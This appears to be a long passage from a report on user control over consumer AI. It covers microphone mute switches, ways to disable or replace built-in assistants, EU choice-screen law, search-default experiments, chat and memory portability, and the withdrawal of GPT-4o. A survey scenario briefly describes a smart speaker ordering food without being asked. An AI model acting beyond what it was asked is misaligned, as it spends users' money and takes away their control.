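Sound is harder to block than light, so Candid Mic cuts the microphone's power instead of covering it. It meets the first two principles but only half of the third, because it stays on until the user remembers to close it. An Echo's mute button meets the first principle well, because the user presses it on the device, but meets the second poorly, because the user has to trust that the red light is accurate. The Echo's microphone is also on by default.

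The third principle conflicts with hands-free use, the main attraction of a smart speaker, because the microphone turns on only when someone opens a case. That is a much greater loss for someone who bought the speaker because reaching for switches is difficult than for someone sitting beside it. Lau and colleagues cite research in which people with disabilities found that smart speakers made them more independent. A microphone that is off by default could protect these users' privacy but reduce their autonomy. A microphone that is on by default, with a switch that cuts its circuit, would suit them better if someone they trust can operate the switch.

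### Wearables, and what the switch cannot reach

Wearable devices run on batteries, so the wearer cannot silence them by pulling the plug. Two older Amazon products offer other ways to turn off the microphone. To turn off the microphones on the second-generation Echo Frames, a pair of glasses, the wearer presses a button twice and a status light flashes red, according to Amazon's *Turn Your Echo Frames (2nd Generation) Microphones On or Off*. This also turns off phone notifications, so the wearer may miss messages. Amazon's *Mute the Microphone on Echo Buds with the Alexa App* explains that the microphone on these earbuds stays on until the wearer mutes it in a phone app or takes out both buds. Taking out the buds matches the wearer's intent well, but the wearer still cannot see whether the microphone is off.

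Some newer AI pendants and glasses have a switch comparable to an Echo's and others do not, and a button with a light is not enough to tell them apart. A buyer would need to know whether the control cuts power to the microphone and whether software can override it. People nearby cannot press the button or easily judge what it does. The three principles do not solve this problem, because Do and colleagues limit them to devices that the user owns.

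The switch affects only the speaker's own microphones. A muted Echo still accepts voice commands through the Alexa app and a voice remote, according to Amazon's *Turn Your Echo Device's Microphones On or Off*. Muting also doesn't affect data the company already holds. Customers can tell Amazon not to save voice recordings, but by default it then keeps the text transcripts for 30 days. After a customer deletes recordings and transcripts, Amazon may still keep records of what Alexa did in response and systems it has trained on the data. Only one of the 17 owners in Lau and colleagues' study had ever deleted a recording.

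Muting also helps little once an assistant has acted. One scenario in the Saudi study described a speaker that overheard plans for a family gathering and ordered food without being asked. One participant said he would cancel the order and remove his credit card, which would undo the purchase and prevent another, while unplugging the speaker would do neither.

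## Turning off, removing or replacing a built-in assistant

Many people get an AI assistant they never asked for because a company adds it to a browser, operating system or messaging app they already use. Some of them want no assistant, while others want a competitor's. A visible control probably helps people who want no assistant more than those who want a different one, because it is easier to reject a familiar product than to choose one they have never tried.

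### Four controls that are easy to confuse

A settings page may let users hide an AI feature, disable it, uninstall it or make another product the default, and what remains afterward depends on which option they choose.

| Control | What changes | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | The button or prompt disappears from the screen | The feature itself, including any process running in the background |
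| Disabling | The feature stops working | Model files on the disk, and data the provider has stored |
| Uninstalling | The app leaves the device | The account, its stored data, and the same assistant inside other programs |
| Changing the default | Links, searches or requests go to another product | The old product, which is still installed and may still be prominent |

Updates can weaken all four. A new version may bring back a hidden button, reset a preference or add an AI feature that the old setting does not cover. An exit is weaker if users have to find and refuse each new feature instead of refusing them all once.

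Changing a default can also leave the old app in a prominent place. On most Android phones, Chrome stays pinned to the dock at the bottom of the home screen even after people choose another browser, according to *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026). Recent versions of Apple's iOS replace Safari in the dock with the newly chosen browser.

### Firefox, Copilot and Meta AI

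Mozilla added a page of AI controls to its Firefox desktop browser in February 2026. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* lists five features that people can manage separately: translation, descriptions of images in PDFs, suggested tab groups, link previews, and a sidebar for a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. A single switch, labelled "Block AI enhancements", blocks all of them and the pop-ups that promote them. It also blocks generative AI features that Mozilla adds later, and Mozilla promises that updates will not change users' choices.

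The switch covers only Firefox's own features, so Google's AI summaries would still appear because they are part of a web page. Blocking the sidebar also doesn't delete the user's account or past conversations with the chatbot company. Privacy Guides' *Firefox 148 Releases with Promised AI Killswitch Feature* (2026) notes that the controls make it easier to see where data goes by labeling which features run on the device and which send data elsewhere.

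Reports differ on whether Firefox 148 blocks AI features by default, which matters because many people never open the settings. Privacy Guides and heise online's *Firefox 148 brings central AI control and new web standards* describe the features as blocked until the user allows them. Mozilla's own post, which is probably the better guide, describes the block as something users turn on.

Microsoft's Copilot is harder to remove completely because it is in several products. By 2025, people could uninstall the Copilot app on Windows 11 like any other app, but this did not remove the Copilot features in the Edge browser or Word, which had their own settings.

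WhatsApp users had fewer options. When Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in Europe in 2025, people could ignore it or delete their chats with it, but they could not remove it. Meta also barred other AI companies from offering their assistants through WhatsApp, so users could not replace Meta AI there, though they could still open a competitor's own app. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into the policy in December 2025 and sent Meta new charges in April 2026 on possible interim measures to reverse the exclusion, according to the Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

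### What European law requires

In the European Union, some of these controls are a legal duty. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for gatekeepers, which are very large platform companies that the Commission has designated, and Article 6(3) of the act deals with removal and defaults. It has three main requirements:

- **Uninstalling:** a gatekeeper must let people easily uninstall any app on its operating system. It may make an exception for apps that are essential to the system or device and that other companies could not technically offer on their own.
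- **Changing defaults:** it must let people easily change default settings on its operating system, browser or virtual assistant that steer them to its own products.
- **Choice screens:** when people first use a search engine, browser or virtual assistant named in its designation, it must ask them to choose a default from a list of the main providers.

A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, as *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (Vasquez Duque, 2025) notes. *Designing Value-Based Platforms* (Stiehle, Funke and colleagues, 2026) translates the act into strategies for software designers. It groups the right to uninstall a default app with the right to switch to another under the heading "Changeable Defaults".

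The rules only partly cover AI assistants. In April 2026, the Commission's list of designated services had 23 entries, including Windows, Android, iOS and WhatsApp, but no virtual assistant. Companies therefore did not have to show a choice screen for assistants. The uninstall rule appears to cover the Copilot app, because Windows is a designated operating system. But the rule concerns whole apps, so it appears to give phone owners the right to delete WhatsApp but not the Meta AI assistant inside it. Mozilla is not a gatekeeper, so it offers its controls voluntarily.

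This could change without a new law. The European Commission's *DMA Review* explains that the act already covers AI that is an integral part of a designated service, while a separate AI service would need its own designation. The Commission plans to assess whether some AI services should count as virtual assistants. It has also pressed gatekeepers to make defaults easy to change and to give competing AI services equal access to their operating systems.

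ChatGPT's designation in August 2026 did not fill this gap because it was made under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). That law concerns platforms' responsibility for content and, unlike the DMA, does not give people rights to uninstall products or change defaults.

### An experiment with search engines

Search engines provide some of the best evidence on whether these rights change what people use. Google has long paid to be the default in many browsers, and its critics and defenders disagree about whether people use it out of habit or preference. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with American desktop users recruited in 2024 from an online survey panel. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The main analysis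 covers the 1,461 people who met the study's criteria and kept the extension for two months. About 96 percent of them used Google at the start, and the rest used Microsoft's Bing.

The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to a control group or one of three treatments. The active choice group chose a default search engine and received instructions for setting it. The default change group could earn $10 by using Bing for two days, and nobody reminded them to switch back afterward. The paid trial group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks, and then had to make an active choice.

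| Group of Google users | Bing's share of searches during the paid period | Bing's share later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | no payment | about 1% |
| Active choice | no payment | 2.5% in the last week |
| Default change | 73% | about 40% after four weeks |
| Paid trial, then active choice | 60% | 22% in the last week |

The paid trial figures combine the three payments and include people who turned the offer down. They exclude people whose Bing results the researchers had altered in a further experiment, described below.

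Asking Google users to choose a search engine made almost no difference, as only 1.2 percent of those in the active choice group decided to switch to Bing. People in the paid trial group were asked the same question later, after many of them had used Bing for two weeks. Of those who had switched for $10, 33 percent kept Bing once they had no financial reason to. In an exit survey of people who stayed with Bing after the trial, 66 percent said it was better than they had expected, and 57 percent said they had got used to it.

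Bing kept an even larger share in the default change group, although those participants had to use it for only two days. Experience accounts for some of this, since 38 percent of those who stayed with Bing said they wanted to keep using it. However, 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort. People in the paid trial group had less chance to forget, because the second survey asked them to choose.

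Allcott and colleagues use a simple model to separate these explanations. Leaving out some details, the share of people who use the search engine that is not their default is

share = (1 − φ) × S(q − c)

Here φ is the proportion of people who never pay attention to the choice, q is how much better or worse people believe the alternative is, and c is the burden of switching. S gives the proportion of attentive people who would choose the alternative, given q, c and their differing tastes. An active choice removes the effects of φ and c but leaves q unchanged, so people who think poorly of Bing still reject it. A trial can change q. A new default gives the other company the users who aren't paying attention.

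The researchers estimate from the experiment that switching costs were negligible but that 34 percent of people were persistently inattentive. Leaving a desktop search engine was already easy, so following the usual advice to make leaving easier, by removing the last few clicks, would have changed little.

Another test suggests that beliefs about Bing were too pessimistic. For some people in the $10 trial, the extension reversed the order of Bing's results on each page, putting the least relevant first. This lowered their opinion of Bing's links slightly more than ordinary experience with Bing had raised it. Google users had apparently expected results almost that bad. But Bing use among people shown the reversed results fell by only 3.4 percentage points, and the estimate is consistent with anything from no effect to a drop of about 9 points.

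The experiment did not cover phones or search bars built into an operating system, where switching may be harder. Survey panel members may respond more to a $10 payment than other people do, and the participants were younger and more educated than American adults in general. Only 32 Bing users faced an active choice, and only 33 received an offer to try Google.

### A choice can help people without changing the market

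Of the few Bing users who had to make an active choice, 14 percent decided to switch to Google, compared with 1.2 percent of Google users who decided to switch to Bing. Some Bing users had apparently kept a default they did not want, so asking people to choose helped a larger share of users where the default was less popular.

Allcott and colleagues used their model to estimate the effects of different policies in the American desktop market. They measured the benefit to users as consumer surplus, the dollar value people get from a product given their preferences.

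| Simulated policy | Change in Google's market share | Change in consumer surplus per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice for everyone | +0.2 points | +$5.47 |
| Choice screen in Chrome only | −1.3 points | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default everywhere | −39 points | −$73 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen in Chrome | −15 points | +$0.06 |

Active choice for everyone would provide 92 percent of the benefit that users would get if they were fully attentive, perfectly informed and able to switch without effort. Nearly all of this benefit would go to people who use Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, but prefer Google. Google's market share would rise slightly, so a regulator who looked only at that measure would conclude that the policy had failed. Making Bing the default everywhere would greatly reduce Google's dominance by leaving many people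 with a search engine they like less.

For user autonomy, then, a choice screen should be judged by how many people end up with the product they would choose if they were paying attention and had tried the alternatives. The number who switch is a poor measure. The dollar figures depend on the model and are rough estimates. The $73 loss, for example, would be larger if the researchers had not capped how strongly any one person could prefer Google.

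### What choice screens did in Europe

Europe has used choice screens since 2010, when Microsoft began to show one for browsers on Windows. Vasquez Duque estimates that this screen reduced Internet Explorer's market share by about two percentage points. The browser was already losing users in countries without a choice screen.

To measure the DMA's effect, Vasquez Duque compared page views in EU countries with those in other high-income countries. The law reduced Google's share of searches by 0.56 percentage points and Chrome's share of browsing by 1.8 points. No competitor gained much, and Firefox and Opera each gained less than half a point. Vasquez Duque concludes that most people confirm the choice they had already made.

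Akesson and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion by comparing Mozilla's daily counts of Firefox copies in use in 27 EU countries and 43 others from 2022 to 2025. Starting 15 months after the DMA's rules took effect, Firefox use in the EU was 113 percent higher on Apple's iOS than it would have been without the choice screen, and 12 percent higher on Android. Mozilla supplied the data and employs two of the paper's seven authors, so it has an interest in the result. The comparison with other countries is a reasonable check because Firefox use followed similar trends in both groups before the law.

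The two papers can be reconciled. A browser with 1 percent of the market that grows by 113 percent still has only about 2 percent, so a choice screen can matter a great deal to a small competitor and the people who choose it while having little effect on the market leader.

The gap between iOS and Android probably has more to do with who saw the screen. Apple showed it to existing users when they first opened Safari on a compliant version of iOS, then again after a later update if Safari was still their default. Android showed it mainly on new or reset phones. Akesson and colleagues roughly estimate that Android's screen raised Firefox use by 33 to 68 percent among people who saw it. They cannot fully isolate this explanation, because the two systems' screen designs and users also differ. Low exposure would also have lowered Vasquez Duque's estimates, which average over everyone, including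 people who never saw a screen.

Google has lost much more search share where regulators banned exclusive deals than where they only offered users a choice. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, found that interventions reduced Google's share by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area but by more than 10 points in Russia and Turkey. Turkey didn't use a choice screen. According to Vasquez Duque, it stopped Google from requiring phone makers to install its search engine exclusively, and Huawei then made the Russian search engine Yandex its default. Russia combined a choice screen with a ban on such deals. Yandex was already well known in both countries, so the same policy might achieve less where Google has no strong competitor.

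### Is a visible choice enough for an assistant?

The search results mostly concern replacing one product with another. Turning an assistant off is a different decision, because people can know they dislike what they have without trying something new. Evidence from another part of the DMA suggests that many people will refuse what a large company proposes when it asks them directly. Gatekeepers must get consent before they combine a person's data across services. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reports that more than 45 percent of users withhold this consent from some gatekeepers, and up to 90 percent do in some situations. The design of the consent screen affects these rates, so they do not measure preferences precisely.

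For people who want no assistant, a clear switch such as Firefox's may therefore be enough, provided they see it. A switch in a settings menu reaches only those who look for it, much as Android's choice screen reached mainly those with new phones. Asking everyone once, when the assistant first appears, would reach more people. The question would need to include "no assistant" as an answer, rather than only list competing assistants the way existing choice screens list browsers and search engines.

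Whether people replace an assistant probably depends more on their experience with the alternatives. If they think poorly of them because they have never tried them, most will keep the default when shown a choice screen. A trial period followed by a choice could help, as it did for Bing. But a compulsory trial would give everyone an assistant they had not chosen, and some would hand personal information to a second company before they could refuse. A voluntary trial would avoid this but reach fewer people.

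Assistants also differ from search engines in ways that could make these estimates too high or too low. Many people already use several assistants, so they may know the alternatives better than Google users knew Bing. But an assistant that stores information about its user becomes harder to replace over time, whereas a search engine works reasonably well from the first query. A built-in assistant may also have access to messages, files or settings that the operating system denies to competitors. If so, people could choose a competitor, find that it can do less and switch back, even if it is the better product. The equal access the Commission is seeking might fix that, but a choice screen would not.

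People can judge a search engine after a few queries, but two weeks may be too short to reveal the rare, serious mistakes of an assistant that acts as an agent. Changing the default assistant also affects only new requests, so users still have to stop the old agent's tasks and revoke its access separately.

Even for search, the evidence on phones is incomplete. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment with 15 conditions on computers and iPhones. Some iPhone users choose from a list of search engines, some see the same list with Google last or missing, and others have their default changed to DuckDuckGo. The researchers planned to check after a delay whether people kept the new search engine and whether their opinion of it had changed. A similar experiment with assistants could add a group that can choose to have no assistant, and record whether those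 who choose none still have none after the next update.

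## Moving chat history and memory to another chatbot

A person who has used one chatbot for years may hesitate to leave because a competitor's would have no information about them. They might want to take their chat history, which consists of transcripts of past conversations, and the chatbot's memory. Memory is a stored profile of the user that the chatbot draws on later, with entries such as their job, family or preferred tone. By late 2026, people could move at least part of both between the main services, but they had to do the transfer themselves.

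Ana, an imaginary freelance translator in Germany, has used ChatGPT for two years. Its memory holds her clients' style rules and some details about her family, and her chats cover a health problem and a dispute with her landlord. She wants to try Gemini or Claude without explaining her work again.

### Getting the data out of ChatGPT

Ana requests an export in ChatGPT's settings. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the download link can take up to seven days to arrive and expires 24 hours later. It downloads a ZIP file, a compressed folder containing her conversations in JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. The folder also has a viewer that lets her search the chats in her browser without uploading them. Epoch AI, a research group with a tool for analysing these exports, says they also include images, audio and billing records.

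The export cannot recover chats that Ana has deleted. Someone who uses ChatGPT through an employer's Business or Enterprise workspace cannot request an export and has to ask the workspace's owner. People who merge a personal account into such a workspace may lose access to earlier export links, so OpenAI advises them to download and check a copy before merging.

Ana has to collect her memories separately. MemoryPlugin's *Export your ChatGPT memories. Take them anywhere*, a page from a company that makes memory tools, tells users to copy them from ChatGPT's settings or ask the chatbot to write out everything it remembers. Copying from the settings is safer, because the chatbot can leave things out of its reply without any sign.

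Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* describes a similar process for Claude. Users can request a download of their conversations and account data on the web or in the desktop app, but not on a phone, and the link again expires after 24 hours. MemoryPlugin reports that the download includes a file of Claude's memories.

### What Gemini and Claude accept

Gemini comes closer to a complete move. Ana can upload the ZIP file from ChatGPT, and within about a day her old chats appear next to her new ones. She can then continue them in Gemini. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* also describes a separate tool for memory. Ana pastes a prompt from Gemini into ChatGPT, then pastes ChatGPT's answer back into Gemini.

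Claude offers only the second route. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains that Claude extracts the key information from the pasted text and saves it as individual entries that the user can review. Anthropic calls the feature experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Claude would probably keep Ana's style rules but might not keep the details about her family.

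| Destination | What the user can bring | What the user gets | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | A ZIP file of chats, up to 5 GB, and a memory summary | Old chats to continue, and remembered details | Adults with personal Google accounts; regional limits described below |
| Claude | A memory summary | Separate memory entries, but no old chats | Web and desktop only; no regional limit listed |
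| Another personal ChatGPT account | A file of exported conversations | Reference material for one new chat | No transfer of memories, settings or subscription |

Google at first left out the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users* reports that the UK roll-out began on 29 April 2026. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports that both import tools were coming to European users. heise online's *Google expands Gemini in Germany with personalization features* reports that people in the EEA would initially get a limited version of Gemini's personalisation, so Gemini might do less with Ana's data than with an American's. Google was still promoting both tools in November, in *How to transfer your chat history into Gemini* (2026).

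The memory route can lose information twice, once when the old chatbot writes the summary and again if the new one stores only part of it. With Gemini's prompt, which 9to5Google reproduces, the user asks the old assistant to "sum up what you know about me". Anthropic's prompt calls for every stored memory, in the user's own words where possible and without summarising, so it should lose less at the first step. It also includes a request to confirm that the list is complete, but this adds little assurance because the same model wrote the list.

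According to Gend's *How to Import ChatGPT & Claude Chat History to Gemini*, Gemini imports only text, not images or project files. Users have to transfer an agent's skills and connections separately.

OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* says that people cannot move memories, custom instructions or GPTs (customised versions of the chatbot) even between two ChatGPT accounts. Anthropic also does not let people import an export into a second personal Claude account. Neither company would lose a customer by offering these transfers, so their absence suggests that moving is hard partly because companies give it low priority, and not only because they want to keep customers.

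A personal copy can also be useful to people who stay with the same chatbot. Anthropic replaced Claude's memory system in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, users who thought Claude had forgotten something after the change could export their old memories until 9 September. Anyone who noticed a gap later would have needed their own copy.

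### What Article 20 covers

Ana also has a legal right to some of this data. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people obtain the personal data they have "provided" to a company and pass it to another without hindrance. This right applies when the company processes the data by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. The company must supply the data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, such as ChatGPT's JSON files, rather than as screenshots.

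People can also ask one company to send the data directly to another, but only where this is "technically feasible". The law does not require companies to make their systems compatible, so a company that has never built a connection can say that a direct transfer isn't feasible. Android Authority notes that Gemini's import tool does not connect to other chatbots, so Ana has to download and upload the files herself.

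The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that promotes portability, is working on a common format for chatbot conversations, described in its *AI & Data Portability*. *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025), also from the Initiative, proposes that companies check each other's security and verify the user's identity before a direct transfer. Without such checks, someone who broke into Ana's account could send two years of her conversations to a service they chose.

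It is less clear whether Article 20 covers a memory profile. The AI Downside's *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026) says that the right extends to data a company observed about the user but not to data its system inferred or generated. European data protection authorities made the same distinction in 2017 guidelines, before chatbots had memories. A memory profile contains both kinds of data, as some possible entries in Ana's profile show.

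| Possible memory entry | Origin | Does Article 20 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Always use British spelling" | Ana typed it as an instruction | Yes |
| Usually works before noon | The service logged when she was active | Probably, if it only restates the log |
| Has two regular clients in Lisbon | The model condensed several chats | Unclear |
| Seems anxious about money | The model guessed from her questions | Probably not |

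Ana seems to have the stronger argument on the third entry, since the facts are hers and the model only shortened them. If she has read and corrected an entry in the settings, she could also say that she has now provided it herself. She could argue for the whole profile because Article 20 exists to make switching possible, and the profile is what she would miss most. The company could answer that "provided" does not normally mean "concluded by someone else", and that it should not have to give a competitor the results of its analysis for free. The guidelines and the wording of Article 20 favour the company on the fourth entry.

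Two things make the gap less serious. The GDPR's separate right of access, in Article 15, covers personal data more broadly, including inferences, although it doesn't include a right to direct transfer. And if Ana can move her transcripts, the new chatbot can make its own inferences from them. The gap therefore matters more if she moves to Claude, which does not import old chats, than if she moves to Gemini.

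ChatGPT and Claude now let users read and copy the memories saved about them. This may be more than Article 20 of the GDPR requires, so a company could later make it harder without clearly violating the article. The Digital Markets Act has a broader portability rule that also covers data generated by a person's activity, but neither that rule nor the act's rule on choice screens applies to AI assistants yet.

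Some legal scholars think portability law in general doesn't go far enough. *Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues, 2025) argues that the current rules mainly serve the companies that hold the data. It proposes that people keep their data in a secure space of their own and let services access it there. Ana would then not need to export anything, because her profile would never have belonged to ChatGPT, but she would be responsible for securing her data. Co-author Paulius Jurcys has a commercial interest in the proposal because he co-founded Prifina, a company that promotes this model.

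### Taking sensitive chats to a second company

An import copies data without removing it from the old service. Unless Ana deletes her ChatGPT history, two companies will hold the conversations about her health. Google saves imported chats in her account activity and uses them to improve its services, including by training AI models. She can delete a single imported chat or a whole import, but she has to know to do so. Gemini's memory is also on by default in Europe, and many people don't change default settings.

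The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, built a tool called Selective Memory to let people choose what they take. Tech and Social Cohesion (2026), in *How to Divorce Your Chatbot*, describes how it works:

1. The user loads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on their own computer.
2. The tool searches for keywords and patterns and flags conversations that may be sensitive, for example about health, money or location.
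3. The user decides which conversations to keep and what to black out.
4. The tool produces a cleaned file for the new service.

All of this happens on the user's device, so no third company sees the chats. The code is open, and the rules are simple enough for outsiders to inspect and change. But simple rules make mistakes. A search for "diagnosis" would miss a message in which Ana writes only that the lump turned out to be harmless, and it would flag a medical leaflet she translated for a client. The final review therefore matters more than the flags, but most people may not read through two years of chats.

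Tech and Social Cohesion points out that which chats are sensitive depends on where the user is. In Goma or Aleppo, a chat that reveals someone's ethnicity or attendance at a protest could be more dangerous than one about their finances. A readable export file on a phone could also incriminate its owner at a checkpoint. Selective Memory does not solve that problem, because it needs the full archive before it can clean anything.

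The tool also requires users to install Python, a programming language, which will put off most people. This matters less because CDT presents the tool as a demonstration meant to prompt AI companies to act. A company could offer the same choices on its own export page. The cleaned archive is most useful for services that import chat files, which include Gemini and Meta's assistant, according to Tech and Social Cohesion. People moving to Claude can more simply delete lines from the memory summary before pasting it.

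Some people may prefer to leave their chat history and memory behind. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) argues that people normally benefit from each other's forgetting, which allows for forgiveness and change, whereas a company's records can last indefinitely. In one of its scenarios, a provider cites old conversations in a dispute with a customer who has no comparable record. This imbalance is a reason to download the archive even without plans to switch, but also a reason not to hand it to the next provider automatically. The paper offers propositions for others to test and contains no data of its own.

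### How often people use these rights

Most evidence on compliance comes from outside AI. In a 2019 study that Fenwick and colleagues cite, Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson sent companies 230 portability requests under the GDPR. They received files in many formats, and some files did not meet the law's standard. In the United States, Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data* found that a quarter of companies and a third of data brokers failed to fulfil requests under state privacy laws. Those were requests for access, which a company can grant without making the data useful to a competitor.

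The main chatbots do comparatively well, since a consumer can request an export in a few clicks, but that does not make the whole process easy. *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (Borem and Dusseault, 2026) names poor usability, incompatible systems and a lack of trust between services as the main obstacles. In the walk-through *Here's How To Switch From ChatGPT To Claude Without Losing Any Information*, Shanklin (2026) calls the move simple for people who know where to look.

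The companies' help pages do not include figures on how many people export their chats, how many of those import them elsewhere, or how many later stop using the old service. Readers would need all three numbers to judge whether the feature works as an exit, because many people may export only to keep a backup, and many may switch without exporting.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) provides indirect evidence from a survey of 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou ran the survey in June 2026 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and weighted the answers to match the population of AI users. Zou works for Profound, a commercial firm.

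Four in five respondents had tried a second assistant. About 43 percent named different main assistants for at least two kinds of task, such as coding and personal advice. ChatGPT was the primary assistant for 58 percent of respondents, Gemini for 25 percent and Claude for 7 percent.

In the month before the survey, 85.7 percent had used ChatGPT and 77.4 percent had used Gemini. These shares add up to 163.1 percent, so at least 63 percent used both. Many of Ana's American counterparts would therefore be choosing between two products they already know.

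These figures probably overstate how adventurous the average user is, because people who take online surveys for money may try more software than others do. But the 43 percent could be too low, because someone who uses AI for only one kind of task cannot name two main assistants, even if they switch between two every day.

The same survey suggests that many people would import sensitive chats without knowing the consequences. About 60 percent of respondents did not know whether their assistant's provider trained models on their conversations, although more than 80 percent were concerned about how companies use them. In hypothetical choices between subscription plans, respondents valued keeping human reviewers out of their chats at $11.20 a month and keeping the chats out of training at $2.97. An import page that mentioned only training would leave out human review, which people seem to care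 about more.

### Does memory lock people in?

Many people in the field believe that chat history and memory make it harder for users to switch chatbots. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* argues that companies increasingly gain a lasting advantage by understanding individuals over time, and warns that this knowledge could end up in closed systems. Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026) warns that AI companies could trap users by holding their data, as earlier online services did. Companies use the same idea to attract customers. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* says, "You've spent months teaching another AI how you work."

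The argument is plausible because switching chatbots takes more work as the current one stores more information from use. Suppose Ana would need three hours to give a new chatbot the information ChatGPT already has. It would be rational for her to stay with ChatGPT even if the new one were slightly better. A ten-minute import that preserved most of that information would save her nearly all of that time.

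Zou's results are hard to reconcile with a strong claim that memory traps people, because fewer people should then be dividing their tasks between assistants. Gemini's primary users reported the lowest switching costs of any group, at 2.9 on a five-point scale, but were the least likely to rely on several assistants, at 38 percent, compared with 51 percent of Claude's primary users. Many Gemini users seem to stay for reasons other than switching costs, such as habit or satisfaction.

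But people who use two assistants may still find it hard to leave either one. Ana might use Claude for code and still depend on ChatGPT for her translations because it has her clients' rules stored. Claude was the main assistant for 33 percent of coding tasks in the survey, far above its overall share of 7 percent, and its share was significantly lower for companionship. A programmer can give a new assistant the relevant files, whereas the details a companion chatbot has stored about someone's life may exist only in its memory. Memory could explain this pattern if it locks people in mainly for personal tasks, but so could Claude being better at coding. Zou assumes, but does not test, that accumulated context makes switching harder.

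A simulation in *Fairness for niche users and providers* (McKinnie and Canel, 2025) is another reason to doubt the value of a portable profile. It used real ratings to model film recommendations for 6,040 viewers, who could choose between a general recommender and one that specialised in horror. For horror fans, the average match between recommendations and taste was 0.246 without that choice and 0.501 to 0.525 with it. Fans who took their profiles with them scored 0.501, almost the same as the 0.508 for fans who started from nothing.

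Those viewers benefited because they could leave. The result may not carry over to chatbots, because a film service can learn someone's taste from a few days of clicks, while a client's style rules are harder to guess. The simulated viewers also never had to explain anything twice. Still, the simulation suggests that a new assistant can make up for a missing profile if it suits the user much better, and that memory matters most when the two products are about equally good.

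Memory probably discourages some people from moving their most personal or specialised tasks to another chatbot, but it has not stopped most users from trying competitors. The size of the effect is unknown because people with long histories also tend to like the product and might stay anyway.

### How to test whether export leads to switching

Many people who export their chats have already decided to leave, so a test of whether importing chats and memory makes people switch would have to assign the import at random. Researchers could offer people who mainly use one assistant a free month with a competitor, and give a random half of them a working import of their chats and memory. They could also track a third group that gets no offer to see how many people switch anyway.

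The free month matters because people may not switch if they expect little of a chatbot they haven't tried, as happened with search engines in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. If only the import group tried the competitor, the researchers could not separate the effect of the imported memory from the effect of the trial. They would also have to count everyone offered the import, including people who never used it, or the comparison would again be skewed toward the most motivated people.

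Researchers should measure what share of a person's requests goes to each assistant over several months, recorded with consent and broken down by task. A questionnaire could miss people who keep paying for the old service but hardly use it. With usage records, researchers could also tell whether people had replaced an assistant or added a second one, which Zou's survey could not do over time. To find out whether the import supported autonomy, they would need to ask people at the end which assistant they preferred and check whether they were using it.

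Such a study would have to be fairly large. If 5 percent of people switched without an import and 8 percent switched with one, researchers would need roughly 1,050 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If a smaller study found no effect, that would be only weak evidence that imports make no difference.

A cheaper but weaker test would compare how people's use of ChatGPT and Gemini changed in the United States, Britain and the EEA as Google's import tools arrived at different times. But Google introduced Gemini's memory in Britain and the EEA together with the import tools. If more people there moved to Gemini afterwards, they may have come for its new memory feature, whether or not they imported anything.

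## The withdrawal of GPT-4o and the option of a local model

In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, until then the default model in ChatGPT for most people. Unlike people who move their chat history to a competitor, these users did not choose when to leave. They kept their accounts, chats and memories, but a different model now answered. Many wanted the old model itself, which no export file contains. OpenAI could not have taken away a model stored on their own computers, but GPT-4o was never available in that form.

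### How GPT-4o left ChatGPT twice

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and retired GPT-4o and several other models in ChatGPT at the same time. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that this happened without notice. Users lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, and their old conversations then opened in the new model. One aim was to spare people a confusing menu of models. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025), a router would analyse each request and decide which of two GPT-5 models should handle it.

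Complaints began within hours. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and watch how much they used it. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, says in Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit* that people need some predictability about major changes, which OpenAI already gave its enterprise customers.

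| Date | What OpenAI did | Who could still use GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT | Developers, through the API |
| 12 August 2025 | Restored it for paying users | Paying users and developers |
| 13 February 2026 | Retired it from ChatGPT again | Developers, and organisations that had built it into custom GPTs |
| 3 April 2026 | Removed it from those custom GPTs | Developers |
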